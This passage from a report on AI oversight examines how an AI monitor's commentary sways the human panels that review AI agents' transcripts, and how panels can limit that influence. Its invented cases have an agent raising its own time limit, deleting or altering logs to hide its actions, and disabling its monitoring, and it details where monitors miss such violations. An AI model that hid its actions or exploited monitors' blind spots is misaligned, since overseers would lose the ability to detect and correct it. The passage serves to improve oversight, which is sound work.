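One dissenter may also make it easier for others to disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from several AIs at once. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement only confused people. An objection from a human colleague might have a similar effect to the single dissenting AI, although the experiment did not test this.

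### When the panel's votes are used to grade the monitor

Many organisations also use human reviewers' majority verdict to measure the monitor itself, as Netflix does each week with its judge. This measurement is circular if the reviewers have read the monitor's remarks.

In the example, the monitor misjudges 150 of every 1,000 transcripts. A panel that has not seen the monitor's remarks disagrees with it on 141 of those. The panel also wrongly disagrees on 49 transcripts that the monitor got right, so the two agree on 81% of transcripts. This agreement rate slightly understates the monitor's true accuracy of 85%.

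A panel that has read the remarks disagrees with the monitor on only 69 of its 150 errors, and on 12 of the transcripts it got right. Measured agreement rises to 92%, even though the monitor is no better than before and the panel grading it has become less accurate.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, reports an experiment that closely matches this case. The researchers recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York with 20 themes, such as "employers" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

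The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the five people also chose, depending on how many of them had to agree.

| Votes required | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Requiring more reviewers to agree did not remove the model's influence. A four-out-of-five majority of assisted people endorsed more of GPT-4's labels than a bare majority of unaided people did. Unanimous agreement rose most when the labels were already highlighted, from 8% to 38%.

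People with GPT-4's suggestions spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided people, although part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted people felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided people, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

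The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every label the people chose and adds no others. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the majority that had seen its suggestions. When they repeated this with Llama, Meta's open model, the score rose by almost the same amount, from 0.44 to 0.79.

Part of that rise could be a real improvement in the human labels, as with the policy specialists who saw GPT-4's labels, because nobody independently established which labels were right. The experiment shows that a model's score can rise by two-thirds without any change in the model, but not how much of the new score is undeserved.

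GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the speakers. Unaided majorities found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while majorities that had seen the suggestions as plain text found 19. Similarly, a review panel could report that one kind of violation was nearly five times as common as another panel had found because its monitor used a broader definition.

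Reviewers who see the same suggestions agree more with one another, so high agreement would not reveal the problem. A second model may not be an independent check either, since Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than either model's matched those of unaided people. Outsiders may not even have the agreement figures. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times in October 2026 cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long machine-written texts, which found that more than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed.

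Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper about testing search engines, that such labels can also distort later work. People who see a language model's answer first tend to conform to it, especially as they tire, so labels that humans have supposedly verified come to match the model's. Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect. If developers then tune their systems on those labels, the systems learn the model's preferences and score well on any test that rewards them. A new system that is better than the model will lose marks where its correct answers differ from the model's.

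They demonstrated this circularity with 60 search systems from a 2024 research competition and Umbrela, a program that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is. Umbrela and human assessors initially disagreed about which system was better in only 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela's grades to reorder every system's results. This improved the results according to the human assessors too, but Umbrela could no longer measure the improvement accurately. Its disagreement with the humans rose to 18% of pairs, and it gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1 when the humans' labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72.

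That demonstration used the model's grades directly, as if a panel had adopted every verdict. Human reviewers who adopt only some of the verdicts should weaken the loop but would not eliminate it. If engineers trained their next monitor on the verdicts of the five reviewers in the example, 81 of the old monitor's 150 errors would enter the training data as correct answers, compared with 9 if the reviewers had never seen its remarks.

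## When does commentary make reviewers more accurate?

Commentary helps most when it points to a flaw that reviewers would have missed but can confirm once they look. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people checking summaries missed 73% of the flaws that the writers had deliberately hidden in them, compared with 55% when they could see an AI's comments. An organisation that withholds commentary to protect reviewers from wrong comments therefore also loses the benefit of correct ones.

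The OpenAI experiments are fairly close to monitoring, because reviewers read an AI's comments on outputs that were often written by AI. But they worked alone on short texts, and their main task was to list flaws, not to vote on a verdict.

### Flaws that people miss on their own

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. Reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing honest work, and some from people who had hidden a flaw. Assisted reviewers saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt, edit or ignore each one.

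Reviewers who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unaided reviewers. When writers had deliberately hidden a flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with critiques, compared with 27% without them. The second result is more convincing because the writers knew what they had hidden, so a reviewer couldn't score by accepting a plausible but false critique.

The writers also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. The valid share hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), while the number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. By these figures, invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Assisted reviewers gave the model's own summaries lower ratings and found fault with 78% of them, compared with 54% for unaided reviewers. The critiques may have caused some of that increase simply by making people readier to find fault.

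Two years later, another OpenAI team tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to find such bugs. The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

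CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. The researchers therefore had some contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These contractors wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors did, with fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, though, so they seem to have contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. That is encouraging for panels that review a monitor's commentary, but the assisted contractors still reported more nonexistent bugs than unaided ones.

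CriticGPT also criticised some answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". People who reviewed those answers with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received a similarly poor rating. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which may have been worse to begin with, and because some false critiques may have convinced people. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

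In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The paper lists 28 comments about AI reviewers reading the code behind a paper. One scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a problem that could undermine the paper's core data. Another scientist, however, had checked an AI reviewer's point with Claude Code, an AI tool that could share the reviewer's blind spots.

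In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and some of them also got GPT-4's guidance on how to do the research. The paper stresses how hard it is to help people judge the output of an AI that is usually but not always right.

Checking remarks also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta of an AI that suggested code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the suggestions only to the code's author and collapsed them on reviewers' screens. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company also found that changes with automated comments took longer to complete on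 average, although developers acted on many of the comments. If commentary slows reviewers down, a fair test should compare them with unaided reviewers who are given the same extra time.

### How people with AI compare with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments across many tasks. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

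The first figure is the relevant one if an organisation needs people to make the final decision, and it supports showing them the AI's output. The second figure also matters if the organisation could let the monitor decide alone. Both figures are overall averages, so we can learn little from them about reviewers whose job is to catch the monitor's mistakes.

The results also depended on who was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single set of experiments:

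| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People were more accurate with the AI's help on both tasks, but they beat the AI alone only on the bird images. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, commentary is safest with skilled reviewers, although less skilled reviewers may gain more from it.

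An update covering generative AI found the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

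In the update's exploratory analyses, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so the many experiments with crowdworkers may understate what professional evaluators would gain. People also gained more when the AI's output included explanations, although GPT-4's recommendations led to better screening of health proposals without reasons than with them. The studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too, so the update doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain. Its pipeline may also have introduced errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

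### The break-even rule

Commentary raises reviewers' overall accuracy when

a × G > (1 − a) × L

where a is the monitor's accuracy, G is the reviewers' gain in accuracy on cases it gets right, and L is their loss on cases it gets wrong. If L is above zero, the monitor's accuracy must exceed L ÷ (G + L). For the first section's invented reviewers, that gives the threshold of 62.5% (25 ÷ 40). If reviewers lose nothing when the monitor is wrong, as may be true when they see only evidence, any gain at all is worth having.

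The rule should be applied separately to each kind of error, because a monitor may be much better at catching some kinds than others. Suppose 110 transcripts contain a violation. The agent exceeded its time limit in 100 of them and altered a log to hide its actions in the other 10. The monitor catches 90 of the time-limit violations and 2 of the altered logs. With its commentary, reviewers' accuracy rises 15 points where the monitor catches the violation and falls 25 points where it misses.

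| | Exceeded time limit (100) | Altered log (10) | All violations (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 90% | 20% | 83.6% |
| a × G | 13.5 points | 3 points | 12.5 points |
| (1 − a) × L | 2.5 points | 20 points | 4.1 points |
| Net change in reviewers' accuracy | +11 points | −17 points | +8.5 points |

The monitor's average of 83.6% is well above the threshold, but reviewers' overall gain of about nine violations comes from finding 11 more breaches of the time limit and 1.7 fewer altered logs. If missing an altered log is more than about 6.5 times as bad as missing a breach of the time limit, the commentary does more harm than good. The organisation may have set up the panel because it worries about altered logs. A trial of this size would probably not reveal the problem, since a loss of one or two transcripts out of ten could easily be chance.

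Real AI reviewers can be this uneven. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on short pieces of code, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs hard to recognise without specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, all five runs missed the planted bug, raised another issue and declared the code correct. A person reading that review would have had a specific concern to check and false reassurance about the rest of the code. The tests used only five pieces of code at a time and no human reviewers, so they show that such gaps exist but don't measure how common they are.

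### When the monitor makes no remark

The example assumes that reviewers lose as much accuracy when the monitor is silent about a violation as when it makes a wrong remark, but silence may influence them less. In the altered-log example, commentary would make reviewers less accurate on net only if the monitor's silence lowered their accuracy by more than 3.75 points (3 ÷ 0.8) on the violations it missed. If silence had no effect, the few correct remarks would still make reviewers more accurate.

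How much the absence of a flag *should* reassure a reviewer depends on what the monitor can detect. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain an altered log, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it catches 90% of altered logs, the chance that an unflagged transcript contains one is about 0.1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still 0.84%, and reviewers should search almost as carefully as if there were no monitor. Reviewers can't work out the monitor's detection rate from the fact that a transcript is unflagged.

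A study in Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), found a problem that AI judges hardly ever reported. Clinicians and five AI judges separately rated answers to questions from community health workers. The paper describes the sample as 524 query-response pairs, but each question had six answers, five from language models and one from a clinician, so there were about 3,000 answers in all. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores more than a point apart.

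The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. A match required at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best combination of judges matched them on five. No judge or combination matched them on demographic bias, where nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, although the clinicians had marked some down. Like silence from a monitor, a perfect score gives a reviewer the impression that there is nothing to find.

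Using several monitors might strengthen that impression without making it more reliable. In the Rwandan study, the AI judges agreed with each other more, on average, than the clinicians did with each other, and agreement between the judges and the clinicians was lowest. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of health chatbots, found a similar pattern with two AI judges, which agreed with each other but tended to overlook missing information, subtle factual errors and language-specific weaknesses that people penalised.

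The clinicians in Rwanda never saw the judges' scores, so the study can't show whether clean scores would have made them less alert to bias. The clinicians' consensus also doesn't prove they were right. The judges' instructions were simple and didn't include detailed Rwandan guidelines, and Williams and colleagues think fuller instructions might have narrowed the gap.

The absence of a flag can be informative when a monitor checks for one well-defined problem. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested a judge designed to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such signs in six. The judge had flagged all six, plus five others. With only six real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real cases it catches runs from 54% to 100%.

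The judge was right about all 589 conversations it did not flag, but even a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about 594 of the 600. When problems are rare, an organisation needs to know what share of real cases the monitor catches, which is another reason to sample unflagged outputs.

### False alarms

Reviewers can benefit from a correct remark only if they notice it among the wrong ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, changed 21 monitors that send possible failures to analysts. On a test set of 2,482 artificial cases, the original monitors raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. After the changes, they raised 88, of which 43 (48.9%) were correct.

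The company used different AI models for different monitors and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. It also ran many of the monitors up to five times on each case and sent a case to the main queue only if it failed every run. Cases with mixed results went into a separate, lower-priority record.

If checking a flag takes five minutes, an analyst would spend almost 14 hours finding each real failure with the original monitors, compared with about 10 minutes with the new ones.

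The size of the improvement is uncertain because Rohlfs and colleagues chose the new settings using the same cases on which they reported the results. They also checked the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules and human assessment for the original 4,002 but checking all 88 later ones by hand.

The paper also did not measure how analysts behaved. People who see 166 false alarms for every real one may plausibly stop checking carefully, but the paper cites research which found that product warnings can make people more vigilant. Better precision could even create a new risk. Once half the flags are correct, an analyst who had learned to distrust nearly all of them may begin to accept them, including the half that are wrong.

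Cutting false alarms also left far more cases unflagged, 2,410 of the 2,482 with the new monitors compared with 396 with the original ones. To check that the new monitors still caught serious failures, the company tested them on 570 artificial cases with unmistakable violations, and they caught every one. It did not measure how many moderate or borderline failures they missed, so an analyst still can't tell how reassuring an unflagged case should be.

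## What should reviewers be shown, and when?

Reviewers who will read the whole transcript anyway should record their own judgement before they see a monitor's verdict. This keeps the first judgement free of the monitor's influence, but it may not protect the final one. In the experiment that tested this most directly, many people gave up a correct first judgement after they saw a wrong verdict. When nobody has time for a full reading, showing reviewers passages on both sides of the question is probably safer than showing them a verdict with reasons, although two experiments on showing both sides had conflicting results.

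In the experiments in this section, lay people worked alone on invented criminal cases, meals, incomes or house prices. None of the experiments used AI outputs. Some researchers have designed procedures for reviewing text, but have not tested whether these reduce bias.

### Judging before the AI does

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied whether people judged before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. One group saw the AI's assessment (high or low probability of guilt), confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment on a separate screen and confirmed or modified it. The researchers had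 made up the AI's assessments, which were right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. A second experiment, with 260 people, used nine deliberately easy cases with clearer witness statements and a guilt scale from 0 to 100. Wrong assessments still moved people's ratings by 9 or 10 points. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI's assessment was guilty, the average rating was 18.1 among people who judged first and 28.2 among people who had seen the assessment. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI's assessment was innocent, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8.

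Seeing the AI's assessment first also had a benefit in the first experiment. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

### Whether the first judgement survives

Of the 74 people who judged first, 66.2% were right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment and 43.2% were right afterwards, so at least 17 of them abandoned a correct answer. Among people who saw the AI's assessment first, 34.2% were right while it was on the screen, and the difference from 43.2% could easily be chance. The second experiment gave a similar result, with 31.3% of one group and 29.5% of the other right on all three cases that the AI got wrong.

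Only 10 of these 74 people ended up agreeing with the AI. The answer scale had three levels, so the other 32 who were wrong must have chosen "medium probability of guilt". In the group that saw the AI's answer first, only 15 of 76 people accepted its wrong assessment. This doesn't support the claim in the University of New Hampshire's blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, which cites the experiment as evidence that people who see an AI's answer first usually agree with it blindly. The AI mostly made people unsure. A review panel that must vote "violation" or "no violation" has no middle option, so we can't tell from this experiment how such doubts would affect its votes.

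The wording on the screen may have contributed. After the reveal, participants had to confirm or modify *the AI's* assessment, so someone who disagreed with "high" may have felt "medium" was a reasonable modification. A screen that showed Ana her own recorded vote and let her keep or change it might preserve more first judgements. In an earlier experiment described by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's estimate, and then predicted again. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases, but they also knew the program was right just 68% of the time, which may have made them more willing to disagree with it.

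*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

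When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, unaided people were right 49% of the time, and people who saw the suggestion immediately were right 8% of the time. People using the three slower designs were right 27% of the time, so those designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the slower designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%), which implies that the slower designs lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the questions the AI got right. The slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

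Participants also found the slower designs more complex. A busy reviewer who dislikes the procedure and knows she can revise her vote later could enter a careless first answer just to reach the commentary. An organisation can discourage this by giving the first answer its own purpose, for instance by scoring the monitor only against votes that reviewers cast before seeing its commentary. If the reviewers' job is to check the monitor, it doesn't matter much whether they later change those votes.

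Agudo and colleagues did not report how long either procedure took. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which people decided faster and felt more confident when they saw the AI's advice first. In two studies it cites, radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Another study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. Having reviewers judge first can therefore cause under-reliance on the AI as well as prevent over-reliance.

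At least one tool already requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes this software, which is for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers. After reviewers finish, the program shows the two evaluations side by side, highlights the differences, and supplies the AI's justification for each criterion with excerpts from the document. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one simulated review of a research paper and did not test it for bias. The side-by-side comparison could help reviewers find their own mistakes, but it also gives them a full written case against their judgement all at once.

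### A procedure from forensic science

Forensic scientists have a more gradual alternative called linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) proposed in *Letter to the Editor- Context Management Toolbox*. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records what it shows and how confident they are. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after making this record. The procedure limits the changes they may make afterwards, and they must document every change.

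A linear approach is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who starts with the suspect's print may then "find" matching features in a smudged print from the scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because an official inquiry had found such reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

A later version of the procedure also covers the order in which examiners receive everything else. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that they should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying the procedure to real cases, and a review panel could adapt this worksheet.

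Good evidence shows that context sways forensic experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These findings explain why laboratories might want to control what examiners see and when, but they don't show how much doing so improves examiners' accuracy.

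For a review panel, the transcript is like the print from the crime scene, and the monitor's commentary is like the material that comes later. Suppose we use the version of the invented case in which the agent also deleted a log at message 330, the rules forbid that deletion too, and the monitor missed it. Ana doesn't know whether the monitor flagged this transcript, because the panel's queue mixes flagged and unflagged ones. She reads all 400 messages with the monitor's running remarks switched off.

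| Stage | What Ana sees | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules and the transcript, with no remarks | Violation: deleted a log at message 330. 70% confident |
| 2 | A pointer to message 212 | The agent doubled a number in a settings file; purpose unclear. Still 70% |
| 3 | The monitor's claim that this number is the time limit | Checked in the settings file and true, so a second violation. 95% |
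| 4 | The full remark, with motive, verdict and confidence | No change. No message supports the claimed motive |

Ana found the deleted log with the monitor's running remarks turned off, and she might have missed it had they been on. The pointer at the second stage still let her benefit from what the monitor had detected.

The order of the last two stages follows from the forensic criteria. Ana can check in the file whether the number is the time limit, but the claim that the agent changed it "so that a slow experiment could finish" is an interpretation, and it also reveals the verdict. If she read both together, she would be checking the fact already knowing what it was supposed to prove.

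Logging matters most for someone like Ben, who had read message 212 and thought it harmless. Suppose he recorded "no violation, 80% confident" at the first stage and wants to switch after seeing the verdict. The panel could let him add new findings freely but reverse a recorded one only if he cites a message that changed his mind. He would then have to go back to message 212 and find out what the number controls. If it controls a download timeout, he would have a reason to keep his vote. However, Ben could get around the rule by citing the same message as the monitor without reading it.

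The larger problem is time. If the first reading takes an hour and the later stages take ten minutes, five reviewers will spend almost six hours on one transcript. If the monitor's remarks let each reviewer go straight to the flagged passages and finish in fifteen minutes, they will spend an hour and a quarter in total. Most organisations could therefore use the full procedure on only a small share of transcripts, such as those with the most serious consequences.

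### Evidence without a verdict

Evidence pointers save most of that time, because a reviewer can go directly to the relevant messages. They also seem fairly safe, since people who checked Gemini's sentences with only quotations and search results did not do significantly worse when the AI checker was wrong. But the monitor still selects the evidence when its verdict is hidden, and a selection of accurate quotations can mislead a reviewer.

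Suppose one transcript in ten contains a violation, and Ana is reviewing a transcript with six relevant messages. Three of them each double the odds of a violation and the other three each halve them, so the chance of a violation is still 10%. If the monitor points only to the three incriminating messages, and Ana assumes they are all the relevant evidence, she will multiply the odds by eight and put the chance at 47%. Checking the monitor's quotations against the transcript would not reveal the problem, because each one is accurate.

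A monitor usually selects evidence in this one-sided way because it is meant to find violations. Ana can partly correct for this by reading the messages around each pointer, but the message that explains the agent's behaviour may be two hundred messages away.

Reviewers may also ignore evidence if they can't tell what it is supposed to show. In one condition tested by Le and colleagues, people estimated whether a house's price was low, medium or high. They saw how strongly each feature counted for or against a model's prediction, but not the prediction itself. Many found this hard to interpret and relied on the house's features instead. A pointer to message 212 is easier to use than statistical weights, but a reviewer who doesn't know which rule it concerns might still look at the message and see nothing unusual.

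### The case for and the case against

A monitor could reduce the selection problem by presenting evidence on both sides. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a decision aid shows people the evidence for and against each answer they are considering instead of recommending one. A monitor built this way would show Ana the messages that suggest a violation next to those that suggest an innocent explanation.

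Two experiments from 2024 tested the approach. Le and colleagues, a team that includes Miller, ran the one with the more favourable results. They asked 302 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses with help from a model that got half of them wrong. The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's.

| What people saw | Matched when the model was right | Matched when it was wrong | Difference |
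|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with the evidence on it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8 points |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 5 points |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, no prediction | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22 points |

People who saw the prediction agreed with the model almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Showing evidence on all three prices reduced agreement much more where the model was wrong than where it was right. It also improved people's combined scores for accuracy and confidence, without taking them noticeably longer. No group worked unaided, so the experiment can't show whether any of these displays was better than no help.

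Showing people evidence on every option can still mislead them. In a smaller follow-up, participants saw one house where all the evidence about a medium price was favourable and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this display answered "medium", but the correct answer was "high". A model that misinterprets a case will probably misjudge the evidence on both sides, and a monitor that fails to flag a deleted log as important won't list it under either heading.

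The second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each, such as age and education. Some participants worked unaided, and others saw a model's estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative AI group saw no estimate and clicked a button to see each side of the evidence.

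Kornowicz scored accuracy with the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the probability a person gave, and o is 1 if the individual earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Estimate | 0.173 | 41.2 |
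| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Its members took significantly longer over each decision than unaided people, by about 25%, but did not report more mental effort. Only 62.6% of them opened both sides of the evidence for all four individuals.

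The evidence may also have drawn attention away from the individuals themselves. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those who worked unaided mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. The evaluative AI group may just have had more to write about, but people who received explanations with nurse schedules also looked less at the schedules they were judging.

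The two tests differ in ways that could explain their results. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz left people to ask for it. Kornowicz's participants also made only four decisions each, which gave them little time to learn how to use the evidence. A panel that tries this format should probably show both sides by default. Even then, reviewers may benefit less from a good monitor, as happened when people saw two opposing fact-checks of Gemini's sentences.

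A two-sided display can also make a clear case look doubtful. If an agent openly disabled its own monitoring, a monitor told to argue both sides would still have to write something in the agent's defence. It would be better to let the monitor leave a side empty when it finds no argument for it, though reviewers might then read the empty side as a verdict.

### People write the criteria and the AI searches

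In all these designs, the AI decides what is relevant. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide instead. Dietz, one of the researchers who described the rubber-stamp effect, compares three ways of combining human and AI judgement.

People can verify an AI's proposals and correct those they disagree with. This is quick, but they see the AI's answer before they have formed their own. They can instead judge without seeing it, which avoids its influence but leaves them without help on a difficult task. Dietz points out that people who must give a long answer a single score get tired, miss details, and change their standards as they go. She prefers to have people decide what a good answer must contain and the AI only look for it.

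In her prototype, a person reads outputs from different AI systems in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes. In her example, the outputs are about the effects of demand for avocados, and the person notes a rise in crime in Mexico. The AI rewrites the note as a question that it can check against every output, and the person can edit the wording. The person also marks each item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The program then shows which outputs match, with quotations and a grade from 1 to 5, so the person can see whether the question is too broad or too narrow.

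The AI may tidy a person's wording but may not suggest criteria. Every criterion therefore starts with something a person wrote or highlighted, and anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a particular item and passage. The paper demonstrates the prototype but reports no user tests, so we don't know whether working this way leads to better judgements than verifying proposals or judging blind.

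A panel that reviews agents could write questions for the monitor, such as "Did the agent change a limit on its own run?" and "Did the agent delete or alter a log?" The monitor would return the matching messages, and reviewers would decide whether each one was a violation. In the invented case, this would have shown the panel message 330 if someone had thought to ask about logs beforehand and the monitor had recognised the deletion.

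Two steps could let the AI's influence back in. When the program shows people which passages match their question, they may reword the question to suit what the AI is good at finding, and stop asking about things it can't detect. At the end, they check whether the ranking of systems fits their impression and can adjust the weights. That may catch errors in the matching, but someone with a favourite system could keep adjusting the weights until that system ranked first.

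Criteria also can't cover violations nobody has imagined. Dietz has people read real outputs before they write criteria, which helps, but an agent may do something in its five-thousandth transcript that it never did in the first fifty. A monitor that only answers the panel's questions would not report it, but one free to comment on anything might notice it.

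## How can a panel detect and limit the influence that remains?

A panel can measure how much commentary sways it by hiding the remarks from some members and comparing their errors with those of members who read them. It can then let the blind members' votes decide the most serious cases. Telling everyone to ignore or distrust the remarks is easier, but probably removes only part of the influence. The evidence on such instructions comes from studies of mock jurors, doctors diagnosing invented patients, and people answering test questions. No published experiment seems to have tested these safeguards on a panel that reviews AI outputs, so the case for split panels and planted errors rests mainly on the logic of controlled experiments.

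### Telling reviewers to ignore or distrust the remarks

Courts have the longest experience with this problem, because judges must tell jurors to disregard evidence they should not have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the judge's instruction did not eliminate the effect.

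An instruction to ignore evidence can also backfire. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?*, it may strengthen the evidence's influence, or make jurors try so hard to ignore the evidence that they lean toward the defendant. A reviewer who tries hard to ignore a monitor's "violation, 90% confident" might likewise dismiss a real violation.

In a 1997 experiment, jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it as unreliable, but not when the judge excluded it on a technicality. A technicality gives jurors no reason to think the evidence is false. Reviewers who must ignore a monitor to keep their judgments independent are in much the same position, because they may know that the monitor is usually right.

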